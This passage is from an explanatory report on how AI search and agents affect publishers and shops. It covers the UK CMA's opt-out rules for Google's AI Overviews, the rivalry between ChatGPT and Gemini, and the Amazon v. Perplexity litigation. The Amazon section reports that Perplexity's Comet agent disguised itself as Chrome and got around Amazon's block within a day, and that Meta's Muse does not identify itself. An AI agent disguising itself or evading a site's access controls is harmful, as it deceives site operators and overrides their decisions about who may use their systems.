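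The CMA changed its January draft in several places, as it explains in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). The draft left out fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job such as writing overviews. Publishers objected that Google could fine-tune its model on their material instead of retrieving it. Google replied that fine-tuning did not take readers away from anyone, and that excluding a site might harm its ranking because Google uses the same models to judge relevance. The CMA added fine-tuning anyway, and Google later said it did not expect to need another control for it. Google does not have to remove pages it used for training before the publisher opted out.

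Google won some other arguments. The CMA dropped a proposal that Google publish measures of how factual its answers are, because rivals would not have to publish theirs. It also declined to make Google let publishers opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode separately. Some publishers wanted separate opt-outs because they might want to leave AI Mode but feel unable to leave the overviews, which usually appear at the top of the results. Google said the two increasingly work as one product.

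Many publishers, their trade bodies and the BBC wanted Google to run separate crawlers instead. The CMA judged that this would be about as effective as better controls, since somebody would still have to check what Google did internally with the pages its search crawler had fetched. It rejected the idea because of the cost. Google put its own costs at more than £150 million a year, and the CMA roughly estimated that 30% more crawling would cost websites and their hosts at least £25 million to £50 million a year in data transfer.

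These figures are uncertain. Google described its estimates as directional only, and Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many sites, argued that publishers would block the crawler they didn't want and so have no more traffic to serve than before. With separate crawlers, publishers could also identify each one in their server logs and block it themselves, without trusting a setting that Google operates. The CMA considered this advantage unnecessary for its purposes.

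### What Google's opt-out does

Google began testing its opt-out, a switch in its Search Console dashboard, with some site owners in Britain on the day of the CMA's decision. According to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026), the switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the overviews in Google's Discover feed. A site that uses it no longer appears in these features or gets visits from them, and Google no longer uses its pages to write their answers. Google says the switch does not affect ordinary results and is not a ranking signal.

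Google plans to offer the opt-out switch worldwide, which goes further than the British order requires (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). It has also added more links and website previews to its AI answers (Hutchinson, 2026, *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews*), which gives publishers a reason not to opt out.

The protection has gaps. Google may not pay a third party to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may still use open-source datasets, which can contain copies of the same pages. The effect on ranking is also uncertain. Google told the CMA that a site that leaves AI Overviews gives up chances to attract clicks, which might affect its traffic, and the CMA accepts that Google may be unable to prevent every such indirect effect. A second requirement, imposed on 17 June, offers some protection by requiring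 Google to rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features, according to the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026).

The opt-out covers a publisher's pages but not the facts in them. If a newspaper opts an exclusive story out of AI summaries, Google can still summarise other outlets' rewritten versions of it.

Publishers seem to have been slow to use the switch. At an industry event on 30 June, speakers told publishing executives that it would be a "travesty" if none of them tried it. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, also notes reports that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out. Google's compliance reports to the CMA must include usage figures for each control, so better evidence should follow.

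It is unclear whether the reported threat would break the rules. The example in the ban on penalties is worse treatment in ordinary search, which is different from refusing to sign a separate contract. Google could also say that it has no reason to pay for pages its AI isn't allowed to use. But the CMA says that one purpose of the requirement is to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to supply its AI services along with search, and access to paid deals is an incentive.

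### Why one site gains little by leaving alone

A publisher that uses the switch removes its pages from the overview, but the overview remains. Suppose ten gardening sites answer the same question equally well, and people search for it 1,000 times a day. Without an overview, the sites share 600 clicks, or 60 each. With one, they share 350 clicks on the ordinary links, and the sites cited in the overview share another 30. These figures are invented but roughly follow the results of the randomised experiment.

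If n sites stay in the overview, and n is at least 1, then

clicks for a site that stays = 35 + 30 ÷ n

clicks for a site that leaves = 35

If every site leaves, Google has nothing to summarise, the overview disappears and each site gets 60.

| Sites that stay in the overview | Clicks for each site that stays | Clicks for each site that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | n/a |
| 9 | 38.3 | 35 |
| 5 | 41 | 35 |
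| 1 | 65 | 35 |
| 0 | n/a | 60 |

A site that opts out alone falls from 38 clicks a day to 35, because it loses its share of the citations and the readers who stop at the summary still don't visit it. If all ten opted out, each would get 60 clicks, a gain of 22. But then any one of them could return as the overview's only source and get 65. A second site would return to get 50 rather than 35, and the others would follow until all ten were back at 38. Economists call this a collective-action problem, because each site does best by staying in, whatever the others do, but all ten end up worse off than if they had all opted out.

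The result is less bad for websites if Google needs several sources to write an answer. Suppose it needs at least three and all ten sites have left. No site would then have a reason to return alone, because one site could not bring the overview back. Getting enough sites to leave would still be difficult. Until eight of the ten had gone, those that left would only lose clicks, while the sites that stayed picked up their share of the citations. On most subjects, Google also has far more than ten sites to choose from.

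The example also assumes that the overview stays just as good after a site leaves. If it gets worse, some readers will go back to the ordinary links. The site that left would break even if those links regained 30 clicks a day, or 12% of the 250 they lost to the overview, since its own share would be 3. But the other nine sites would get the remaining 27 clicks without giving anything up.

If a publisher whose page is the only good source opts out, Google may have no overview to show, in which case the publisher gets back all the clicks it lost. This may apply to a local paper's report of a council meeting or a detailed review of an obscure product, until someone else rewrites it. It hardly applies to advice on weeds, where one page can easily replace another.

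### Radsch's objection and the regulator's answer

Radsch argues that opt-outs by individual publishers will do little to undo the harm that AI Overviews cause. The example supports this for traffic wherever pages are easy to replace. When the CMA considered whether opt-outs might make Google's answers worse for users, it concluded that Google's index is so large that it probably contains substitutes for the missing pages. This is good for users, but it also means that Google loses little when a typical publisher opts out.

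The CMA justifies the control more by its effect on bargaining than by its effect on traffic. Several publishers told the regulator that a real choice would help them in negotiations, and one called the ability to withhold consent its main source of leverage. The CMA expects Google to make deals with important publishers rather than lose their content, and says the control could restrain Google even if few publishers used it. It accepts that opting out may still carry material costs, but expects people to keep using the ordinary links for a significant part of their searching, making publishers less likely to feel unable to opt out. The randomised experiment supports this expectation, since few of the recorded clicks went to links inside overviews.

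These arguments are strongest for publishers with material that Google cannot easily replace. A large newspaper with exclusive reporting can credibly threaten to leave. Household tips sites appear to have lost the most readers to overviews. Such a site might lose only a few clicks by leaving, but it would put no pressure on Google, which can find the same tips elsewhere.

Publishers could try leaving together, but the German publishers who refused Google's terms for Google News in 2014 soon gave in. Competing publishers that agree to withhold their pages might also break competition law. The CMA notes that one response to its consultation argued that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined publishers' right, under the European Union's copyright directive, to refuse or charge for the use of their work. The response called for compulsory licensing instead.

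Some publishers asked for an opt-in, under which Google could use a page in AI answers only after its owner had agreed. In the ten-site example, an opt-in leads to the same outcome, because each site still gains by joining. In practice it could make a large difference, because many site owners never change their settings, and Google would lose access to all their pages, which an opt-out lets it use by default. The CMA kept the opt-out and treated consent under copyright law as a separate matter for the government.

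The CMA does not expect its requirement to solve the problem alone. It called control over content a precondition for fairer terms. Its illustrative estimate of the benefit is modest, at £6 million to £17 million a year if the requirement protected 0.2% of British publishers' digital revenue. The CMA regards this estimate as cautious and thinks the true benefit could be very large. It says it will bring forward further measures, if needed, to secure a fair exchange of value. DMG Media had asked it to speed up work on fair terms, including payment.

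Radsch's criticism applies less to the parts of the requirement that give publishers information. Google has to give publishers their appearances, clicks and click-through rates in AI features, combined across AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). It also has to mark visits that come from AI features, so that publishers can see whether those readers stay longer or subscribe. A publisher could use these figures and the directory-level opt-out to run an experiment, withdrawing some sections at random and comparing them with the rest. Mehta had no evidence of this kind from publishers in 2025.

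Google has better evidence from its own randomised experiment. According to the CMA, the experiment found that clicks to publishers' sites fell on searches where Google showed an overview. The CMA did not publish the size of the fall, to protect confidential information.

### Inquiries in Europe, Brazil and India

Other regulators have not yet chosen a remedy. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses online content for AI. European publishers had been pressing for quick action since at least that summer, arguing that they could not opt out of Google's AI without losing their place in search. The worldwide opt-out switch that Google has promised would partly address that complaint, but not the complaint that Google uses their work without paying.

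Brazil's competition authority, CADE, has opened an inquiry into payment to publishers, and India's competition authority is also examining how Google's AI search affects them. All three inquiries were still under way on 20 November 2026, according to Radsch, who wants the authorities to use the randomised experiment as evidence. It would help them establish harm, but to choose between an opt-out, an opt-in, separate crawlers and compulsory payment, they would also need to know what happens when publishers opt out of AI summaries. Britain is the first place where a regulator can require Google to report this.

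## ChatGPT and Gemini as the first place to ask

A publisher's decision to opt out of Google's AI answers doesn't affect the questions people ask other companies' chatbots. OpenAI and Google each want their AI assistant to be the first place people go for a fact, a plan or a finished task. A company that achieved this would have much of the influence that Google's results page has had over which websites people find.

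### What the companies are planning

OpenAI's "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", dated 2 December 2024, became public as an exhibit in the Google search case and is listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025). Much of the text is blacked out. Futurism quotes a passage in which OpenAI planned to start turning ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" in the first half of 2025, one that "knows you, understands what you care about". The assistant would also act for its users and follow them from one channel to another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*. 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone* interprets the plan as an attack on Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

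ETCentric's *OpenAI Seeks to Make ChatGPT New Gateway to the Internet* points out that the document also helped Google, because it supported the company's argument that it faces real competition. Another exhibit complicates that argument. In August 2024 OpenAI, which hoped to build its search on Google's index, wrote to Google's Philipp Schindler about the company's search API, which lets other companies' software query Google. According to testimony at the hearing, Google refused OpenAI's request for access.

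Google is pursuing the same goal with two products, the Gemini app and AI Mode, which each have about a billion monthly users. Since the May 2026 redesign, AI Mode can draw on a user's Gmail and Google Photos, with Google Calendar to follow (Sims, 2026, *Google is remaking Search in ChatGPT's image*).

### How many people use them

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February, and over 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users early in the year but missed that target as competition slowed its growth (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

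The Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That total includes people who use Gemini only once a month, whereas OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT in a given week. ChatGPT's lead is therefore larger than the companies' user figures suggest.

Gemini is catching up in the United States. The measurement firm Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of Americans' prompts to seven assistants fell from 70% in January to 50% in June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not publish its panel sizes or margins of error, as Rijo notes. Salience, a British marketing agency, reports a similar fall in ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites, from about 76% to 52%, using estimates from the traffic firm Similarweb.

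ChatGPT can lose share and still get more visits. Similarweb estimates that total visits to AI sites rose by 70% in a year. If ChatGPT's share fell from 76% to 52% over the same year, its visits still grew by about 16% (1.70 × 0.52 ÷ 0.76 = 1.16).

### What people ask

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), found that most messages were requests for practical guidance or information. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up about 10% of messages. The share of requests for information rose from 14% to 24% in the year to July 2025.

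Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, studied far fewer people in more detail. They recruited 308 Americans who let browser software record the pages they opened, including their chatbot conversations. Two-thirds of the conversations were informational, and in about a third people asked the chatbot to write or make something. In most of the informational conversations, people asked for an explanation or a summary, and in only about 4% they asked for a simple fact. These shares are rough because a small language model sorted the conversations with the help of keyword rules. They suggest that people use chatbots more to have things explained than to look things up.

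OpenAI nevertheless says that ChatGPT has become a large search service. In November its executive Adam Fry put the number of "search-like queries" at roughly a fifth of Google's, according to *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). OpenAI counts only questions for which ChatGPT searches the web, so a definition the model gives from its training doesn't count (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). Ehsan (2026) objects in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* that the comparison lacks a baseline, and Shi and colleagues point out that the source of the Google figure is unknown.

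The claim looks high next to OpenAI's earlier data. A fifth of 16 billion Google searches a day is 3.2 billion, or about 19 a week for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. In July 2025, 700 million people sent 18 billion messages of all kinds a week, or about 26 each. If the claim is right, people may now ask ChatGPT much more than they did, or it may search the web for most of what they ask. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under EU law in August 2026.

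### What happens to searching after people adopt a chatbot

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 Americans in Comscore's desktop panel who started using a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. They dated adoption to the first of three consecutive weeks of chatbot use. Because people who never use chatbots may differ in many ways from those who do, the study compared adopters with people who had not yet adopted a chatbot but later did.

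Shi and colleagues applied nearly the same method to 1,008 households between October 2024 and July 2025, while OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT. The table gives the change in searches per week on Google, Bing and Yahoo.

| Time since adoption | Padilla and colleagues, 2022–2023 | Shi and colleagues, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First three or four weeks | +18.4 (+56%) | +8.8 (+25%) |
| From then to week 19 | −0.3 (could be chance) | −5.7 (−16%) |
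| From week 20 | −7.1 (−22%) | −13.8 (−39%) |

Part of the early rise comes from how adopters are defined, because someone has to be at the computer three weeks in a row to count as one. People may also try a chatbot when a new job or project gives them more to look up.

Gholami and colleagues concluded that chatbots complement search. They studied 4,394 Comscore panellists who adopted a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024, and found a brief rise in searches and a lasting rise in the number of different websites visited each week. But they followed people for only 12 weeks after adoption, and the fall that Padilla and colleagues found began around week 20. The findings on searching are therefore compatible, and the longer studies matter more for Google.

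People chose when to adopt chatbots, so none of this proves that chatbots caused the later fall. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change whose timing users did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. The researchers compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT anonymously with 429 that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT. The ChatGPT households used ChatGPT more afterwards, but their conventional searches did not change detectably overall.

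Among households that had searched little to begin with, searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%. That estimate is probably too high, because these households gained only about 0.11 ChatGPT sessions a week, and each extra session would have had to replace 34 searches. The conversations they were already having may also have replaced more searches once ChatGPT could look things up, but that is unlikely to account for the rest of the drop.

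Padilla and colleagues report that searches phrased as questions fell, while searches for a website's name alone did not. The estimated falls were similar, though, at 33% for questions and 30% for site names. People made so few searches for site names that the 30% could be due to chance.

### Smaller sites and the spread of traffic

In the study by Padilla and colleagues, traffic to the 500 most visited websites did not fall detectably after adoption. Traffic to all other sites fell by 26% from week 20, though this result meets only a loose standard of statistical significance. Traffic to the 4.5 million least visited sites, which together received a quarter of all traffic, fell by 42%. The study measured traffic by the number of web addresses the browser requested, which doesn't translate directly into readers. Small sites depend more on people finding them through search, which would explain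 why they lost the most.

Gholami and colleagues found a rise in the number of different websites visited. The two findings can both be true, because a person can visit more sites and open fewer pages on each. The two studies also, again, cover different periods.

Chatbots could also concentrate traffic by sending users to the same few sites. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each site's share of visits. If one site gets every visit, the index is 1. If two sites get half each, it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Gholami and colleagues calculated it for the sites people visited within five minutes of a question. Among chatbot users, the average was nearly the same after a chatbot question (0.639) as after a search (0.644).

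Shi and colleagues pooled the referrals of all their households and found that ChatGPT's were spread much more widely across sites than Google's, with concentration scores of 0.0055 and 0.0191 respectively. Individual households, however, did not spread their ChatGPT visits more widely than their Google visits. This is probably because ChatGPT sends different people to different specialist sites, while Google sends many people to the same large sites, such as Reddit and Amazon.

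### How many visits chatbots send

Even if ChatGPT spreads its visits across many websites, it sends far fewer than Google. Between October 2024 and July 2025, Shi and colleagues recorded 168,111 visits from ChatGPT to outside websites and 31.5 million from Google, about 187 times as many. Users visited at least one outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never clicked through from it during those ten months.

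The 5.4% may be too low. Total visits come to 0.41 per ChatGPT session, so either the few sessions that led to any visits averaged seven or eight each, or many visits could not be matched to a session. That rate is not far below Google's 0.51 visits per query, but a ChatGPT session can contain many questions, so ChatGPT would still lead to far fewer visits per question than Google.

Gholami and colleagues report a much higher figure, with people visiting an outside website after 70% of chatbot questions. They counted any site opened within five minutes, even if it was unrelated to the answer, so the figure measures how often people kept browsing, whether or not the chatbot sent them to the site.

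Sites funded by advertising did worst, with a share of ChatGPT's referrals 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's. Reference works, software tools and academic sites had larger shares from ChatGPT than from Google. Chatbots supply less than 1% of publishers' page views in Chartbeat's data, so they can have made up for only a small part of the search traffic that publishers have lost.

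Shops have also received little of this traffic. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* covers 973 online shops in the year to July 2025. About 50,000 purchases came through ChatGPT and 164 million through other channels, so ChatGPT accounted for roughly one purchase in 3,300.

Chatbot traffic has grown since then, but websites have little control over it. Salience reports that after a ChatGPT update on 7 May 2026, the share of AI referrals that landed on a site's home page rose from about 25% to nearly 60% in three weeks. Readers who would have landed on an article that answered their question could now arrive at the publisher's home page instead.

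### Why Google's searches are still growing

If adopters search 20% to 40% less, Google's record query numbers need explaining. The effect on the total depends on how many searches adopters make:

fall in all searches = adopters' share of searches × fall among adopters

The 1,008 adopters were about 2% of the households that Shi and colleagues followed. If adopters searched as much as everyone else, even a 39% fall in their searches would have cut the total number of searches by less than 1%. Growth elsewhere could easily offset that, and Similarweb estimates that search grew by 2% in the year to May 2026.

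More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, so Google's potential loss is larger. If adopters accounted for half of all searches and had cut theirs by 39%, Google would have lost about 20% of its searches, and the remaining total would have to grow by 24% to make up for it. Yet Google says its queries are growing at the fastest rate in five years. Perhaps later adopters are less keen on the technology and replace fewer searches. New questions, including those people ask in AI Mode, may also have filled the gap. Google has not published figures that would separate these explanations.

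Most people who use chatbots still rely on a search engine. In the browser study by Gholami and colleagues, only about 8% of chatbot users' browsing sessions included a chatbot. When people switched between the two tools and did not go back, they went from search to the chatbot 60% of the time. In 2025, these users more often ended a task in the chatbot than started one there.

### Defaults, memory and personal data

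Google has long paid phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default, meaning the one a device uses unless its owner changes it, and it has extended the practice to Gemini. The trial exhibits include a Gemini agreement with Samsung from November 2024, and a Google executive testified that Google pays Samsung to preinstall the app. The exhibits also include notes for talks with Apple about Gemini in April 2024. In January 2026 Google and Apple announced that Apple would base its own AI models on Gemini, including those for a more personal Siri.

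A Samsung owner who opens Gemini is using a Google product and can form a habit of returning to it. Someone who asks Siri is using an Apple product, and Apple could later replace the underlying model without the user noticing. The Apple arrangement gives Google a large customer and keeps that business from OpenAI, but it doesn't give Google a direct relationship with Siri's users.

Memory affects whether people stay with an assistant. Suppose an assistant has learned a user's diet, job and current projects, and explaining all this to a rival would take 30 minutes. If the rival's better answers saved two seconds on each of 20 questions a week, the user would need 45 weeks to recover the time. Few people would switch for so small an improvement, so the rival would have to be much better or import the user's history.

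Google starts with an advantage because a Gmail user's bookings, receipts and correspondence are already on its servers. It can personalize its answer to that user's first question, whereas ChatGPT has to learn about the user from conversations or ask for access to their data. This also makes Google's product harder for a newcomer to match, however good the newcomer's model is. But people may hesitate to let a search page read their email.

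So far, an assistant's memory of past conversations does not seem to have done much to keep users from switching. ChatGPT had years of its users' conversations and still lost 20 percentage points of American prompt share in five months, if Comscore's estimates are right. Part of that loss may come from new users choosing Gemini rather than old ones leaving ChatGPT.

### Whether rivalry weakens Google's control

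There is a fairly strong case that AI assistants have given users more choice. Before ChatGPT, people unhappy with Google could switch to Bing or a few smaller search engines that worked in much the same way, but hardly anyone did. Now more than a billion people a week use an alternative. Google has responded by rebuilding its search box and accepting lower earnings per search in AI Mode. Judge Mehta took the new competition into account in his remedies of September 2025. He barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute Search or the Gemini app, but let it go on paying for placement.

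The rivalry is also narrow, since ChatGPT and Gemini together received 80% of the American prompts that Comscore counted. If OpenAI's own comparison is right, Google still handles five of every six searches that the two companies receive. Google can also keep users who turn to the Gemini app instead of its search engine.

Websites have less to gain from this competition than users do. If 1,000 questions move from Google to ChatGPT, and the rates that Shi and colleagues measured still apply, the number that lead to an outside visit falls from about 311 to 54. A publisher that depends on Google would then have a second company to deal with and fewer readers from the two combined. Its best hope is that both companies need its articles and one will pay for them.

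## Amazon against Perplexity and agents that act on websites

People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't go on to visit a website. An agent opens websites, sometimes dozens, but the person who sent it may never look at the pages. A site can therefore get as many visits as before and still lose much of what it used to earn from them. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, over an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. The case has become the leading American test of whether a website can turn such agents away.

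### One purchase, step by step

Perplexity's agent, the Assistant, is part of its web browser, Comet. Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month and made it free that October. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and four other organisations filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. It explains that the browser and the Assistant run on the user's computer, while the AI models that tell the Assistant what to do run on Perplexity's servers.

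Suppose a Comet user who is logged in to Amazon asks for a water filter that costs under $30 and arrives by Friday.

1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it, with the request, to Perplexity's servers.
2. A model there works out the next action, such as typing "water filter" into Amazon's search box, and sends the instruction back.
3. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the results page from Amazon. The browser also sends a cookie, a code that Amazon issued when the user logged in, so Amazon treats the visit as that customer's.
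4. The Assistant takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats while it compares filters and puts one in the basket.
5. The Assistant goes to the checkout, where Amazon already has the user's address and card, and places the order.

Amazon makes the sale, but it misses several things that a human shopper would have brought.

| Stage | What Amazon still gets | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | A request for the page | A person's view of the sponsored products |
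| Product pages | Requests for the pages the agent opens | The chance to persuade the shopper to buy something else |
| Checkout | The order and payment | The chance to suggest another item |
| Afterwards | A record of the purchase | The shopper's habit of coming to Amazon to look around |

Amazon's advertisements still load in Comet, because it opens the same pages as any other browser, but there may be no person looking at them. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's advertisers pay only for views by people, so the company has to identify agents' views and exclude them from billing. Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025. If 1% of that depended on views that moved to agents, the loss would be about $177 million a quarter.

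In the Comet example, Amazon still knows who the customer is. It didn't with an earlier Perplexity feature, "Buy with Pro", which placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity was then Amazon's customer, and the real buyer could have trouble returning a product. Amazon objected in November 2024, and Perplexity agreed to stop.

### What Amazon and Perplexity argue

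Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store in August 2025. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called the user-agent string, and Comet's was identical to Google Chrome's. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity refused to label its agent. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

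Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba (2025), set out the company's case in *Demand to Cease and Desist* four days before it sued. Amazon says it spent billions of dollars on a store that helps customers find the right product, and that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option. For example, it doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery that is already due. Amazon also says Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details, and that Amazon can't manage the risks of an agent it can't recognise.

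Amazon's complaint that Comet disguises itself is stronger than its complaints about how well Comet shops. Amazon gives no figures for how often Comet buys the wrong thing or pays too much, and customers who dislike the results can stop using it. The complaint about disguise doesn't depend on Comet's quality. Shops treat automated visitors differently for ordinary reasons, such as billing advertisers correctly and spotting fraud, and Amazon says its engineers had to do forensic work on network traffic to tell Comet from a person. Amazon puts its losses at "well in excess of $260,000".

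Perplexity answered the suit with a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation". The post argues that an agent acts for its user and should have the user's rights, so a customer who may log in and buy a filter may also have software do it. It also says that the browser keeps passwords on the user's device. Amazon's claim about Perplexity's terms doesn't contradict this, since a company's terms can reserve a right that its product doesn't use. But the Assistant does send screenshots to Perplexity, and a screenshot of an account page would give Perplexity the information shown in it.

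Perplexity also says that Amazon is really protecting its advertising. That motive is plausible, but Amazon could still be right that Perplexity disguised its agent. Amazon has another commercial interest because it offers its own shopping agents, Rufus and Buy For Me (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

### Who "accesses" a website

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

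On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", Search Engine Journal reported. In her view, an agent therefore needed consent from both the customer and the shop. She barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had collected.

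Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals court decision, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Power Ventures ran a service that gathered its users' social media accounts in one place, and it kept connecting to Facebook after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop. The court ruled against the company even though its users had given it permission.

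The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused the order within days, before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. In its opening brief, Perplexity argued that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their own users had chosen to install (PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back*, 2026). Its central argument was that only the users of Comet had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

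Three judges accepted this on 4 August. WSGR, a law firm that advises technology companies, sets out their reasoning in an alert to clients:

- Only a browser communicates with a website's server, and Comet's browser runs on the user's computer.
- Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions, but they never connect to Amazon. Doing so is not "gaining entry" to Amazon's computers.
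- The Assistant can't be the one that accesses Amazon either, because the law applies to persons and the Assistant is a tool, "however advanced" it may be.
- The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The Californian claim failed for the same reason. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally, its customers would have helped it do so, and the judges did not want to criminalise people for shopping with an agent.

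Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at a checkout, while Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges didn't decide how much like a person an agent is, because their reasoning depended on which computers were connected to which.

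This makes the ruling narrower than it first appears. The agent that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025 used a browser on OpenAI's own computers, so those computers did connect to the websites it visited. The judges' argument wouldn't protect that design, even though a user might notice no difference. Lawyers at WSGR advise makers of agents to avoid direct connections for this reason. It is odd for the law to treat the same purchase differently depending on where the browser runs, but the judges were interpreting a law about breaking into computers, and said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

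EFF had also warned that Chesney's reading would give companies a veto over how people read public web pages. That concern is serious, but it applies less to this injunction, which covered only the password-protected parts of Amazon.

### From hacking law to contract law

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026), a lawyer who had called Chesney's decision "shockingly poor", welcomes the appeal ruling but thinks Perplexity may still lose on other grounds. The judges said that Amazon could keep regulating access through its terms of service. Amazon's customers have agreed to those terms, so a customer who sends in an agent that they forbid may be breaking a contract.

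In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that if the user is the one who accesses the site, Amazon could sue the user. He thinks website owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, but they tend to claim too much of it, and ordinary people can't be expected to read the terms of every site they visit. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up tickets, which suggests that Amazon might win against Perplexity on another legal theory.

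Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation matters because the August ruling relied on a particular description of how Comet works, which no court has yet tested at trial.

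The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the terms they had accepted. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Meta had also declined Amazon's request to be removed from Muse. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

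Amazon can block an agent without going to court, but only if it can recognise the agent, and Comet got past one block within a day. Amazon can afford engineers to keep working on new blocks. A small shop or a newspaper has the same legal right to set terms for its site but is far less able to enforce them.

### Google's agents

Google already has permission to visit most websites, because site owners want to appear in its search results. It has been adding agents to search one task at a time.

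The search agents that Google announced with its new search box in May 2026 can monitor things in the background, for example by checking for new flat listings and reporting them to the user. Google had introduced a shopping version in November 2025. The shopper chooses a product and a target price, and Google tracks the price. If the shopper confirms, Google buys the item on the shop's website with the shopper's saved payment details.

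AI Mode takes a request such as a restaurant table for four on Friday, checks several reservation services at once and lists the free times. In the version Google released in August 2025, the user finished the booking on the reservation service's page. The restaurant gets a customer, but that customer may not have opened its website or seen its menu.

Google also calls businesses for users. Someone who needs a pet groomer can have an automated voice call several, ask about prices and appointments, and report the answers. The groomer spends as much time on the call as with a customer, but can't win over someone who is hesitant, because the caller is a machine.

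### Buying without opening the shop's website

An agent that clicks through a shop's pages is slow, and it fails when the shop changes its design. Shops and AI companies have therefore agreed on protocols, shared rules that let an agent deal directly with a shop's software. The protocols also settle the question of consent that Amazon raised, because a shop has to join before agents can buy from it this way.

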